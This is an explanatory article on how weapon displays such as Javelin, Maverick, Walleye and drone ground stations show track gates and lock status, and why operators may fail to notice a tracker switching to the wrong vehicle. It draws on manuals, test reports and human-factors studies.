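# Track gates and lock indicators: how weapon displays show operators what a seeker has acquired

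## What do a track gate and a lock indicator tell the operator?

A track gate is a box or set of brackets that a weapon's display draws around the part of a video image that the weapon's tracking software is following. A lock indicator is any cue, such as a solid box, a colour, a word or a tone, that shows whether the software has acquired something to follow. Both appear in the sights of guided missiles, on cockpit screens and on drone ground stations. Civil cameras that follow a boat or a car use much the same symbols.

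Track gates and lock indicators matter for human control of force because many weapons finish an attack on their own after a person has picked the target. *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (DefenseScoop, 2023) summarises the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If the tracking software shifts to another object, the weapon may strike something nobody selected, and a person may be able to see the shift only on the display.

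### From the scene to the screen

Suppose an operator wants a machine to follow a grey van along a road. A similar van is driving beside it, and both are about to pass behind a tree that will hide them for about two seconds.

The seeker is the sensor in the missile or drone that observes the target and sends its position to the guidance system. On a small drone it may be an ordinary video camera. On the Javelin, an American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, it forms a picture from heat. According to the U.S. Army training circular *Javelin* (2013), it keeps tracking the target in flight and sends the target's location to the electronics that steer the missile. The operator sees the seeker's picture on a display and designates the van, for example by putting a crosshair on it and pressing a control. Designation conveys the operator's intention to the machine, but a simple tracker receives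 only a position in the picture, without the word "van" or the reasons for choosing this van over the one beside it.

The tracker, which is software (or circuitry in older weapons), then takes over and finds the designated patch again in each new video frame. The Walleye, a television-guided glide bomb of the 1960s, did this by comparing the current picture with the one at lock and correcting its course, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Martin Marietta AGM-62 Walleye I* describes. The method worked well on targets that stood out from their surroundings but poorly where contrast was low.

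*Vision-Based Tracking and Motion Estimation for Moving Targets Using Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2008) describes a complete tracking system built from cheap parts at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. A model aircraft carried a black-and-white security camera on a pivoting mount and sent its video by radio to the ground, where commercial software tracked the target. In flight tests, the target was a white minivan driving beside a runway at 4 to 5 metres per second. The operator selected the van on the screen and engaged the lock, and a red gate framed it. Thirty times a second, the software sent a control program the coordinates of the gate's centre, which were the only information the program received from the picture. The program used them to turn the aircraft and the camera so that this point stayed in the middle of the picture, and the aircraft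 circled the van without anyone steering it.

The gate drawn over the video also marks the part of the image that the tracker uses to locate the target, so its size affects both accuracy and the ability to lock. Schafer, a contractor, analysed flight data for one version of the Maverick air-to-ground missile and found that over five years more than fifteen percent of those launched at tank-sized targets had flown over them. The most likely cause was that the gates could not grow as fast as the target's image did during the approach, so the missile computed the wrong centre. The second version of the Walleye used a small gate to gain accuracy, but according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* it then needed even better contrast to lock.

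The word "gate" comes from radar. A range gate is a circuit that passes only the echoes arriving within a chosen time interval, and so from a chosen range of distances, which lets an operator single out one target. *TV Tracker Fits Gate To Target And Reads V-Angle* (Thomas, Collins and Steele, 1978) traces television trackers to radar equipment of the late 1950s. On one of the first, from 1960, the operator could set the gate's width and height and had to keep adjusting the detection level by hand. A 1963 tracker automatically fitted its gate to the target's outline, and a descendant of that design became the starting point for the Maverick's guidance. The Walleye made its first automatic hit in a test, also in 1963, and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, entered service in 1967. According to the Navy training text *Walleye I*, pilots saw two vertical and two horizontal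 lines on a cockpit television, and the small square where they crossed was the tracking area.

### What can happen behind the tree

A tracker has lock when it indicates that it is following something. Before the vans reach the tree, the tracker has lock and the gate is on the right van. Then the tree hides both vans.

Many systems now coast, meaning that the tracker predicts where the target should be when it has no view of it. Dobrokhodov and colleagues needed this often because their tracking software regularly lost the target in flight, mainly through changes of light and radio interference. During a loss, their program used the aircraft's measured motion and its last estimate of the van's velocity. In simulation, the estimates still settled when the target was missing for as much as 45% of the time. However, the prediction assumes that the van keeps its speed and heading. At 4 to 5 metres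 per second, the predicted position moves 8 to 10 metres during two seconds behind a tree. If the driver brakes while out of sight, the predicted position will be a couple of car lengths ahead of the van, and the other van may appear there instead.

The tracker may then find the designated van again. It may find nothing and stop tracking, which is called a break lock (the term also covers an operator releasing the lock on purpose). Or it may start tracking the neighbouring van instead, which is called a track switch.

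| Behind the tree and after | Lock indicator | Track gate | Inside the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting | Depends on the design | Depends on the design; may move along the predicted path | Leaves and branches |
| Designated van found again | On | Around a grey van | The designated van |
| Break lock | Off | Gone, or back to its unlocked form | Nothing that the tracker is following |
| Track switch | On | Around a grey van | The other van |

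The display shows the same symbols whether the tracker has recovered the original van or switched to a different one. An operator who kept watching might notice that the gate came out on the wrong side of the road, or that the van inside it has a roof rack that the original didn't have. An operator who glanced away for those two seconds sees a grey van in a box, as before.

Engineers and testers have not always distinguished between losing a target and switching to another one. Dobrokhodov and colleagues describe tracking with a variable that is 1 when the camera tracks the target and 0 when it does not, which suits their purpose but leaves no value for tracking something else. GAO (1983), the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed trials of the infrared Maverick and found that the definition of "breaklock" had changed between tests. In an earlier European test, it meant that the gate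 drifted off the target without any action by the pilot. Read literally, that includes a gate that slides from one tank to another while the tracker keeps following. The later trials classified breaklocks by cause as intentional or unintentional, and GAO concluded that the rates were not comparable. The distinction matters to the operator because the symbols normally change when the tracker loses a target but may not change when it switches to another.

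### Three questions that a display may answer

An operator may want to know three separate things: whether the tracker is following something, which patch of the image it is following, and whether that patch is the object the operator meant.

A lock indicator shows only whether the tracker is following something. Lt. Gen. Lawrence Skantze, then in charge of Air Force research and development, conceded in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Many Battles of Maverick* (1983) that cannon fire and hot rocks could fool the infrared trackers of the mid to late 1970s. If a tracker is firmly following a hot rock, its indicator is working properly when it shows lock.

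The track gate shows where the tracked target is on the screen. ManualsLib's *Video Tracking Mode* describes a civil camera on which the operator centres a target in a box and engages the tracker. The box then disappears and a "Tracking" icon replaces it, unless the user has chosen to keep the box on the screen. With the icon alone, someone watching two boats cross knows that the camera is following something but has to work out from the camera's movement which boat it is. Many weapon displays combine lock status and target position in one symbol, as the Javelin does with brackets that flash until the seeker locks and then turn solid.

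The tracker cannot check whether the patch is the object the operator meant, because its only record of the operator's intention is the patch itself. Once it has switched to a neighbouring van, the software treats that van as the target and draws an equally crisp gate around it. Some trackers also compute a confidence score, which measures how well the current image matches the reference image, but two similar vans can both match well.

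The operator therefore has to identify the target from the picture and whatever else they know. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1983 that no existing device could tell an enemy tank from a friendly one at a reasonable standoff distance, and that target selection was the pilot's responsibility. Maj. Nick Nicolai, who flew many of the infrared Maverick tests, told the magazine that he looked beyond the tanks' features to where they were pointing and how they were positioned relative to one another, which the gate does not indicate.

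Software has since taken over part of the sorting. Just Security's 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes American drones that recognise and track targets by themselves. Such a drone might label the object in the gate as a tank or a van, which would help an operator who had locked onto a rock. The label would not help in the tree example, where both vehicles are vans and the operator meant one of them.

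The Maverick trials show that a missile can keep a steady lock on something that isn't a valid target. The testers scored whether the pilot had acquired a valid target separately from whether the missile kept its lock. One scenario used a mock fuel depot with two empty earth enclosures, a third enclosure holding a large fuel bladder, and 192 drums. Only the bladder and the drums counted as valid targets. A steady lock on an empty enclosure would have passed the test of keeping lock but failed the test of validity, and only someone who knew the layout of the range could have told the difference. An Air Force official told Congress that the infrared Maverick had shown a sixty to eighty percent probability of acquiring a valid target. The remainder does not necessarily represent locks on the wrong object, because GAO lists such rates both per simulated launch and per pass over the target area,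 and a pass on which the pilot finds nothing also lowers the rate per pass.

### Lock before launch and lock after launch

When the seeker locks determines when an operator can check any of this.

With lock before launch, the seeker locks onto the target while the missile is still on its launcher, so the operator can check the gate on the seeker's own picture before firing. According to Air Combat Command's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2020), a pilot using the television-guided model selects the target on the cockpit screen, centres the crosshairs, locks on and then launches. A Javelin gunner who is unhappy with the picture can go back to the other views without firing, according to *FGM-148 Javelin*, a reference page on the missile. The time for this check is limited, because the unit that powers and cools the Javelin's seeker before launch lasts four minutes. After launch, the gunner can no longer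 check the lock. A Javelin takes about 14 seconds to cover 2,000 metres, and if the van passes behind its tree in that time, the gunner has no gate to watch when the vehicles come out.

With lock after launch, the seeker locks on to the target only once the missile is in flight. *Missile Development Trade Studies to Accomplish Long Range Engagements*, by the Lockheed Martin engineers St. John and Hester, analysed one version around 2000. The missile receives the target's position and velocity, flies towards the target's predicted position, then searches for the target and locks on automatically. In their simulations, the area that the seeker must search grows with every delay. Each kilometre flown before the seeker finds the target adds about five seconds in which errors in the target's speed build up. If a van moving at 4 to 5 metres per second stops just after the missile receives this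 data, the error grows by 20 to 25 metres per kilometre, easily enough for another vehicle to be closer to the predicted position. The operator can check the information sent to the missile but not the lock, because there is none at launch. The paper acknowledges this limit by including, among the situations that favour lock after launch, one with many targets in the area and rules of engagement that do not require anyone to confirm the target before launch.

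Attack drones also mostly lock on after launch, but a video link can let the operator designate the target in flight and see the gate settle on it. The operator sees the target at closer range and in a larger image than a gunner on the ground would have, which makes its identity easier to judge while the link holds. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing the data connection. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could keep adjusting their flight path without the radio signal.

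According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's directive counts both fire-and-forget missiles and homing munitions that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous weapons. An operator selects the target for weapons in this category, but the classification does not specify whether the operator ever saw a gate around the target, or how long before impact they last saw one.

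## How does an operator show the machine which object is meant?

An operator can designate an object by pointing at it, drawing a box around it, or selecting it from objects that software has already marked. The methods differ in which part of the track gate the machine must set and in how they tend to fail.

| Method | What the operator specifies | What the machine fills in | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
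| Crosshair with adjustable gates | The aim point and the gate's width and height | Nothing at first; it follows whatever the gate encloses | Background inside the gate |
| Click on a point | One point | The gate's size, from a default or from the image | The neighbouring object chosen |
| Box drawn by hand | The position and size of the box | Which pixels in the box belong to the object | Part of the object left out |
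| Click on a box the software has drawn | Which of the marked objects to follow | The position and size of the gate, sometimes a label | The wrong one of two overlapping boxes |

Adjustable gates give the operator the most control but take the most work. The gate also has to fit the target closely. If half the gate covers road, half of the reference image is road, which stays behind when the van drives on. A gate that cuts off the van's bonnet causes fewer problems at first, because everything inside it moves with the van, but it gives the tracker less detail to follow and is no longer centred on the van.

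Pointing is quicker, and the Aquila, a US Army reconnaissance drone of the early 1980s, relied on it. Its operator steered the camera until the target lay under a crosshair in the middle of the screen, then switched on the tracker (Hershberger, Murray and colleagues, 1983, *Evaluation of Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle Mission Payload Operator Performance*). In its more precise mode, the tracker had four window sizes and used the smallest that could keep track of the target. If even the largest failed, it switched automatically to matching a large area of the scene, and then followed mostly the ground around the vehicle the operator had pointed at. The ground software that Dobrokhodov and colleagues used with their small aircraft also calculated the tracking box automatically once the operator had steered the camera to the target.

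The Aquila's operator could also touch the screen with a light pen, and the camera would turn towards that spot. The system calculated the turn as if the target were 2.5 kilometres away, so the camera missed at other distances, and the operator needed one to three touches to get within 50 metres. In one of the test formations, the vehicles were 30 to 50 metres apart, so the camera could be aimed within 50 metres of the intended vehicle and still point at the next one.

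Drawing a box around an object takes longer than clicking on it. *BREPS* (2026), a study of software that outlines objects from a user's box, reviews earlier work on how people mark objects in images. One quick method, which uses four clicks instead of a dragged box, took about 7 seconds per object. That is fast enough for labelling photographs, but a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second covers 70 metres in that time. A single drag is faster, but the vehicle still moves during the drag, so a bumper or a whole cab can end up outside the box. When people could mark objects as they liked, they circled them in more than 70% of cases and clicked in fewer than 15%.

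An operator who clicks on a box drawn by the software doesn't have to fit one to the object, but the software must first have found the object. It may not draw a box around a van that is half under a tree. When two vans drive side by side and are seen from a low angle, their boxes overlap, and a click in the overlap falls inside both. The software then needs a rule, such as choosing the smaller box or the one whose centre is nearer to the click. An operator who doesn't know the rule can click on one van and select the other by mistake.

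### Why small objects are hard to hit

Fitts's law predicts how long it takes to move a pointer to a target:

MT = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, D is the distance from the starting point to the centre of the target, and W is the target's width along the direction of movement. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to measurements. a is a fixed time for starting and stopping, and b is the extra time for each unit of difficulty. The logarithm gives the difficulty in bits, which increases as the target gets farther away or smaller. *Exploring Pointer Enhancement Techniques for Target Selection on Large Curved Display* (2025) found that the law accounted for at least 98% of the variation in movement times.

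Suppose a vehicle is 600 pixels from the crosshair, a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit. If the vehicle is 60 pixels wide, the difficulty is about 3.5 bits and the movement takes 0.72 seconds. If it is 12 pixels wide, the difficulty is about 5.7 bits and the movement takes 1.05 seconds, about a third of a second longer. The formula assumes that people take the time they need, but an operator in a hurry may miss instead.

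In *Screen Scaling*, an experiment on moving and stationary targets, small screens cut pointing throughput (roughly, the bits of difficulty handled per second) by around 20%. The formula does not predict this drop, because shrinking the whole picture reduces D and W in proportion and leaves D/W unchanged. A likely reason is that the hand and eye do not become more precise when the picture gets smaller. A portable ground station that shows a wide scene on a small screen therefore has two disadvantages: each vehicle covers few pixels, and each pixel is small.

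A vehicle at long range is usually blurred as well as small. *Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks* (2026) tested how people point at targets of different sizes, distances and degrees of blur. They missed in 2,383 of 12,096 trials, or 19.7%. Distance made no difference to the error rate, but size and blur did, and blur mattered more when targets were smaller. With targets 78 pixels wide, errors never exceeded 6%, even with the heaviest blur. At 12 pixels, the average time for a successful movement rose from 1,113 to 1,521 milliseconds as blur increased, but times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The overall error rate depends on the mix of sizes the experimenters chose, so it is not an estimate for drone operators. The combined effect of size and blur is more likely to carry over to them.

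### When the picture arrives late

Suppose a 7-metre truck drives across the picture at 10 metres per second while the camera stays fixed, and the video reaches the operator 0.3 seconds late. By the time the operator sees the truck, it has moved 3 metres. Its rear edge is 3.5 metres behind its centre, so a click on the centre of the displayed truck lands half a metre inside the real truck's rear edge. A default window around that point would enclose the back of the truck and a good deal of road. With a 4.5-metre car, the same click would miss and land on the road 0.75 metres behind the bumper.

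A longer delay can cause the operator to select a different vehicle. If an identical truck follows with a gap of 10 metres, any delay between about 1.4 and 2 seconds puts the click on the truck behind.

These errors arise when the machine applies the click to its newest frame. The click and the picture match if the tracker works on the same delayed video that the operator sees, as the ground-based software of Dobrokhodov and colleagues did. They can also match with a tracker on board the drone, if each click is sent with the number of the frame the operator was looking at and the tracker has kept that frame. The tracker must then follow the truck from that frame to the newest one, and may lose it or switch to another truck.

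Engineers studied an extreme case of delayed video in the 1970s and early 1980s. The US Army expected an enemy to jam the Aquila drone's video link, and one defence was to send fewer frames, which left the operator looking at an ageing still picture between updates. *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (Hershberger and Farnochi, 1981) reviews a simulation in which operators steered a camera to bring a tank to the crosshair while their drone flew at 50 metres per second. This took 16 seconds at 30 frames per second. At 0.94 frames per second, it took 61 seconds, and the remaining error was about five times as large. At the starting distance of 3,000 metres, those errors would put the crosshair about 2.5 metres from the tank's centre at the higher frame rate and more than 13 metres from it at the lower one.

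Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius (1980), in *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System*, tested whether a better display could make up for the lost frames. Fifteen employees of Hughes Aircraft, in three groups of five, each did 48 trials at four frame rates between 0.12 and 7.5 per second. In half of the trials they searched for a target, and in the other half they placed it under the crosshair. One group steered the camera by pressing on a force-sensitive control, and another moved it in fixed steps with a thumb switch. The third group had a display that cancelled the drone's own motion and marked where the camera was pointing now and where the next frame would be centred.

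At 7.5 frames per second, all three groups placed the target every time. At 0.12 frames per second, or about one frame every eight seconds, success within the 93-second limit fell to 21% with the force-sensitive control and 8% with the switch. This was mostly because people steered too far and lost sight of the target. The group with the extra marks still succeeded every time. Averaged over all frame rates, that group took 6.7 seconds, compared with 78.5 seconds with the force-sensitive control and 60.3 seconds with the switch.

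The results show that a display can compensate for a delayed picture by showing people the effect of their own commands before the next frame arrives. They are weaker evidence about moving vehicles, because the target was a bright rectangle fixed in an aerial photograph. It moved on the screen only because the drone and the camera moved, so its future position was predictable. A low frame rate is also not directly equivalent to a constant delay of 0.3 seconds.

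### What the remedies cost

Freezing the picture lets the operator mark a moving target as if it were still. In an Air Force study that Hershberger and Farnochi describe, the operator first got the target anywhere in view, then held a trigger that froze the picture and let the crosshair move. After placing the crosshair, the operator either pressed a separate button to lock on or let go of the trigger, which brought the chosen area to the centre for another try. This worked as well at one frame every four seconds as at 7.5 frames per second. With ordinary steering, operators acquired the target about 2 kilometres closer when the rate dropped from 3.75 to 0.94 frames per second, a delay of almost 10 seconds at the drone's speed.

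However, most of the targets in the Air Force's research were large and fixed, such as bridges, refineries and dams, which are still in the same place when the picture unfreezes. A truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 20 metres during a two-second freeze, and the operator cannot see what it does in that time. Freezing therefore suits vehicles only if the machine can connect the frozen image to the live one.

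Laboratory tests on moving targets give qualified support for freezing the display. In *Moving Target Selection in 2D Graphical User Interfaces*, a technique that paused the content during selection outperformed traditional ones when targets were small or fast. In *Comet and Target Ghost*, Hasan, Grossman and Irani (2011) tested one technique that gives each moving object a selectable tail and another that provides a still copy of each object to click on. The tail technique beat a cursor that picks the nearest object, but not when it was combined with the still copies.

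Zoom makes the object larger on the screen. Hershberger and Farnochi cite an experiment in which electronic zoom of two and four times improved manual tracking by 24% and 34%. Yet when Hershberger and colleagues gave four operators electronic zoom in the Aquila simulation two years later, nobody used it. Enlarging the pixels added no detail, and the operators thought the blocky picture looked worse. Switching to a narrower lens does add detail, but it shows less of the surroundings. To measure the effect of losing the surroundings, Agin and colleagues changed the field of view while keeping the target the same size on the screen. Placing the target under the crosshair took 41 seconds on average with a 15-degree view and 57 seconds with a 5-degree view, and searching took about twice as long with the narrower view. At the highest frame rate, the difference in placing the target nearly disappeared,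 which suggests that the narrow view mattered most when people were already struggling to keep the target on the screen.

A magnified inset enlarges only the area near the crosshair and keeps the surroundings visible, though it hides whatever lies beneath it. Fitts's law gives a rough estimate of the time it adds. With the same constants as before, moving directly to a 12-pixel vehicle 600 pixels away takes 1.05 seconds. With an inset, the operator first moves to within 24 pixels of the vehicle, which takes 0.76 seconds. The inset then magnifies the area four times, and the operator moves up to 96 pixels to a vehicle that is now 48 pixels wide, which takes 0.44 seconds. The total is 1.2 seconds, only 0.15 seconds longer, and the operator never has to hit anything smaller than 48 pixels. The estimate leaves out the time needed to look from one picture to the other.

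A refinement step lets the operator correct the designation after the tracker has started. On the Aquila, the operator could use the joystick to shift the position of the track gate and crosshair on the target. In one tracking mode, the gate stayed in its new position when the operator switched the function off, but in the more precise mode it jumped back to where it had been before the correction. The operators in the simulation said this inconsistency was the most confusing thing about the console. The function was also slow and had a short range. In missions with Copperhead, a laser-guided artillery shell, the operators had to keep the drone's laser on one tank after another as four shells arrived 30 seconds apart. They hit 2.4 of the four targets on average, and Hershberger and colleagues blamed the limits of this control.

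Separate confirmation adds at least one button press and the time to look. *Human-automation collaborative tracker of fused object* (Stanard, Aspiras and colleagues, 2022), a US Air Force patent, describes a design that uses this time to start tracking. The operator marks a spot in the video, and the software searches nearby for a moving object, starts to follow it and shows its own marker next to the operator's. The operator then decides whether to switch to automatic tracking. Because the software is already following the object, the designation stays on the vehicle while the operator checks it. If the software has picked up the neighbouring vehicle, the operator has a chance to notice before switching. The patent includes no test of how often people would catch this mistake.

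### Hitting the object and choosing the right one

Hasan and colleagues note that moving objects are harder to select than still ones and produce more errors. But *Moving target selection in interactive video*, a thesis that extends Fitts's law to moving targets, found that higher speed makes selection easier when the target is moving towards the pointer. Beyond a critical speed, difficulty depends only on speed, whatever the direction.

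Software can help by making the target easier to select. *An Evaluation Of Techniques For Selecting Moving Targets* (Gunn, Irani and Anderson, 2009) found that two such aids led to fewer errors than unassisted selection. Using eye tracking to select targets has had mixed results. Hild, Gill and Beyerer (2014) gave twelve people a task modelled on video analysis, and one technique that combined gaze with the mouse was slower and less accurate than the mouse alone. In *Moving target acquisition by gaze pointing and button press* (Hild, Petersen and Beyerer, 2016), people looked at a moving target and pressed a button with a hand or foot. They were faster than with a mouse and hit the target about as often.

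Only one of these German experiments used real drone video. Hild, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Pilot study on real-time motion detection in UAS video data*, asked ten people to find and select moving targets, once unaided and once with both gaze input and motion-detection software. The aid reduced their workload and increased correct selections "up to 62%", which could mean by 62% or to 62% of the targets. Because the gaze input and software were tested only together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

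Most laboratory tasks also tell people which object to select. In *MAGNeT* (2025), a study of selection inside a vehicle, participants saw 15 circles moving in random directions. The target was green and the other 14 were white, so a miss was a failure of aim. An operator who has to tell one grey van from another can also aim perfectly at the wrong van, an error the experiment cannot produce.

The Aquila simulation came closer to testing the whole task. Four Hughes engineers, none of whom had worked on the drone, each flew 32 missions over photographs of a terrain model, with different amounts of jamming. They had to find a group of military vehicles, recognise its type, and start the tracker. They found a correct target in 85% of the missions against tank and motorised rifle companies, but only 71% of those against missile launchers, supply vehicles and anti-aircraft guns, which were harder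 to spot. They recognised the type of group correctly 77% of the time. After detecting something, they took an average of about 30 to 37 more seconds to centre it and start tracking.

Jamming slowed the operators but had no appreciable effect on whether they found or recognised the right target. Their errors in choosing a target therefore did not come from the difficulty of steering the camera. The experimenters let a mission continue after a wrong choice because operators would make such errors in combat too. Nothing in the tracking procedure would have stopped an operator from centring the wrong group and locking onto it.

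## What does a Javelin gunner see before and after lock?

A Javelin gunner can switch between four views in a single eyepiece. Three come from the command launch unit, the reusable box of sights and controls that clips onto the missile's disposable tube. The fourth comes from the seeker in the missile's nose. The gunner identifies a vehicle in one of the launch unit's views but locks onto it in the seeker's view, which is the only one with track gates.

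The 2013 U.S. Army circular gives these figures for Block 1, an improved version of the launch unit. The widths at 2,000 metres are calculated from the angles.

| View | Type of picture | Magnification | Field of view | Width at 2,000 m | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Colour, visible light | 4x | 6.4° | 224 m | Watching an area |
| Wide | Heat | 4x | 6.1° | 213 m | Finding vehicles |
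| Narrow | Heat | 12x | 2° | 70 m | Working out what they are |
| Seeker | Heat | 9x | 1° | 35 m | Locking on |

The Army divides the gunner's search into four steps: detecting a vehicle, classifying it as wheeled or tracked, recognising it as a tank or a personnel carrier, and identifying it. Identification matters because allies and enemies may use the same models. The gunners' course taught the first three steps and left identification to the units. In one test with heat images, trainees had to classify 90 percent of the vehicles correctly and then recognise 80 percent of those, so a trainee who barely passed would have recognised about 72 percent of all the vehicles.

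The gunner should have identified the target before switching to the seeker's view. According to the circular, the seeker's picture contains less detail than the launch unit's, but the gunner doesn't need the missing detail because "the gunner already knows what the target is". This is true only if the vehicle in the seeker's picture is the one the gunner identified.

### From flashing to solid

The track gates are the four corners of an open-sided box whose height and width the gunner can change. The crosshairs mark the centre of the target. The gates and crosshairs both go through a short sequence of states.

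| State | Picture | Track gates | Crosshairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker still getting ready | Launch unit's | None | None |
| Seeker active, no lock | Seeker's | Flashing | None |
| Lock attempt | Seeker's | Flashing | Flashing |
| Lock | Seeker's | Solid | Solid |
| After launch | Launch unit's | None | None |

The crosshairs flash while the gunner is commanding a lock and turn solid when the seeker has one. This change is the only sign of lock that the circular describes. The circular's glossary defines "lock-on" only for a training device, as the state in which a simulated lock "has been commanded", which blurs the difference between commanding a lock and having one.

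After lock, the missile's electronics keep the seeker pointed at whatever it is tracking. This makes a track switch harder to notice, because the seeker would turn to follow the new vehicle and keep it near the middle of the picture.

After a break lock, the gates presumably start flashing again. The Army expects break locks in practice, and its qualification tests include re-engaging a target after one.

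### Finding the vehicle a second time

In the wide view, lines on the display mark the area that the narrow view will show, and in the narrow view they mark the area that the seeker will show. If the gunner keeps a vehicle inside the lines, it will be somewhere in the next view, but the lines don't distinguish it from other vehicles there.

Suppose a gunner sees two similar armoured vehicles 15 metres apart at a distance of 2,000 metres and decides that the left one is hostile. Both fit in the seeker's 35-metre view, so the gunner has to pick out the left one again in a less detailed picture, where each vehicle looks a quarter smaller than in the Block 1 narrow view. The best clue is which vehicle is on the left, but this is useless if one has overtaken the other.

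Vehicles farther apart create another risk. At a gap of 40 metres, or about 1.15 degrees, the narrow view can show both vehicles but the seeker can show only one at a time. If the launcher swings by that angle as the picture changes, the wrong vehicle will be alone in the middle of the seeker's view. The gunner may then see a single armoured vehicle where they expected one, with no second vehicle in view to prompt another look.

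The gunner also has to wait about 10 to 15 seconds after activation for the seeker's picture, while the seeker cools down, loads its software and tests itself. The gunner can follow the vehicle in the launch unit's view during this time, but can lose it in a short lapse. At 2,000 metres, a vehicle crossing the view at 10 metres per second covers the full width of the seeker's picture in 3.5 seconds.

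The gunner can adjust the focus, contrast and brightness of the launch unit's heat sight, but these controls don't work on the seeker's heat picture. The U.S. Army warns that a gunner may therefore be able to make out a vehicle among burning wrecks in the launch unit's view but not in the seeker's. The most visible object in the seeker's picture may then be one of the wrecks. In the circular, the Army advises waiting until the vehicle moves away or the temperatures change.

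On the Block 1 unit, the gunner can choose whether hot objects appear bright or dark. According to the circular, the setting also affects the seeker's picture, but the label showing the setting disappears in that view. A gunner who has forgotten the setting could mistake a cold hull for a hot engine.

The change is greatest for a gunner who switches straight from the day sight to the seeker, for example because the launch unit's heat sight is still cooling, which takes 2.5 to 3.5 minutes. The seeker shows only about a thirtieth of the area visible in the day view. It does not show colours or painted markings, so two trucks that were easy to tell apart by their paint may look alike. The circular describes guiding lines only for the heat views, and it covers the case where a gunner cannot find the target in the seeker's picture and has to return to the day view.

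The circular is a training document and gives no error rate for the change of view, so none of this shows how often gunners select the wrong vehicle.

### What the coloured lights cover

Coloured symbols around the picture show the condition of the equipment. On the Block 1 unit, each combination of colour and flashing has its own meaning.

| Light | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solid green | Normal operation | The seeker's view is on |
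| Flashing green | Normal limit reached | The focus will go no further |
| Solid amber | Normal delay | The seeker is still cooling |
| Flashing amber | Act before losing a capability | The seeker's power and coolant will last about 30 more seconds |
| Solid red | Equipment not working | The missile has failed its self-test |
| Flashing red | Act at once | The launch unit's battery has about two minutes left |

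The training course lists 20 status indicators, none of which shows whether the seeker has locked on. They cover the view in use, image settings, power, cooling, faults, the missile's connection to the launch unit and the choice between two flight paths. Every indicator could look normal when the seeker has no lock or has locked onto the wrong vehicle.

The green SEEK light is the easiest to misunderstand. On the Block 1 unit, it means the gunner is looking through the seeker, whether or not the seeker has locked. According to one passage, the light on the older unit comes on within three seconds of activation, several seconds before the seeker is cool enough to provide a picture.

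The designers made some faults more prominent than lock, which has no text message of its own. If the missile overheats or fails to leave the tube, a flashing message appears just above the seeker's picture, where it can catch the gunner's attention without covering the target. The gunner also has to learn that flashing gates are part of a normal sequence, while a flashing amber or red light means the gunner needs to act.

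The course lists the track gates and crosshairs separately, among four indicators that belong to the missile and its tube. The other two are a humidity gauge and a spot that shows whether someone has already used the cooling unit. Trainees had to identify three of the four to pass this part of the course, so they could fail to recognise either the gates or the crosshairs and still pass. Later exercises partly made up for this by requiring trainees to check that both the gates and the crosshairs were solid before a simulated launch.

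### Judging the lock by eye

Solid gates show that the seeker has a lock, but the gunner has to judge whether it is a good one. For a stationary vehicle, the U.S. Army calls the lock good when the gates surround the vehicle's edges. If the gates are too large or too small, the gunner is supposed to release the lock and fit them again. The display shows solid gates whether the fit is good or bad, and it has no number or colour to grade the fit.

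The gunner can use this check to notice gates that enclose too much road, but not gates that fit the wrong vehicle. The check is also less informative when a vehicle is partly hidden. If only the top of a tank shows above a ridge, the gunner fits the gates to that part and can see little else in the box that would help recognise the tank.

During training, an instructor can check the gunner's judgment. The indoor simulator shows the gunner's view on an instructor's screen and records each exercise for replay. The circular tells instructors to watch where trainees place the gates and calls this adjustment critical. Outdoors, the Block 1 launch unit can send its heat picture or the seeker's picture to an instructor's screen through a video socket. In combat, a Javelin team has one to three soldiers but only one eyepiece, so a teammate would normally have to rely on the gunner's description.

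### After the missile leaves

The seeker's picture reaches the eyepiece through an electrical connector between the launch unit and the missile's tube. After launch, the seeker sends its picture only to the missile's guidance electronics. The gunner can still look through the launch unit's sights and may see the impact. The Army lists the narrow view as a way to assess the damage. It also lists the gunner's ability to take cover or move away before the missile arrives as an advantage, but a gunner who does so may not see the impact.

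The Army's account describes a missile that tracks the target and steers itself, and it mentions no link for sending corrections. On this point it is more credible than *Javelin ATGW*, a page on the British hobby site Think Defence, which states that the gunner can observe and control the missile in flight.

The seeker's view changes considerably during the flight. On the usual flight path to a target 2,000 metres away, the missile climbs to about 160 metres and comes down on the vehicle from above. Before launch, the gunner checked the gates on a small picture taken from the ground, often of the vehicle's front or side. The tracker must keep following the same vehicle as its image grows and its roof comes into view. If the tracker switches to a neighbouring vehicle, the gunner may not know until the missile explodes in the wrong place.

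The TOW, an older and heavier anti-tank missile steered by commands sent through a wire, keeps the gunner involved for longer. The U.S. Army's *Improved Target Acquisition System, M41* (2005) describes a launcher whose computer tracks both the target and the missile and sends commands to the missile until it arrives. The gunner starts the track gates with a switch on the handgrip and can control the missile with the tracker's help or manually.

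With this arrangement, the gunner recognises the vehicle and guides the missile through the same launcher sight, rather than switching to the missile's seeker as a Javelin gunner does. The gunner may also notice during the flight that the tracker is following the wrong object, and can fall back on manual control. But the gunner has to stay at the sight, exposed to return fire, while the missile is in the air. A TOW gunner can still choose the wrong vehicle to begin with, and watching it more closely will help only if something about it looks wrong.

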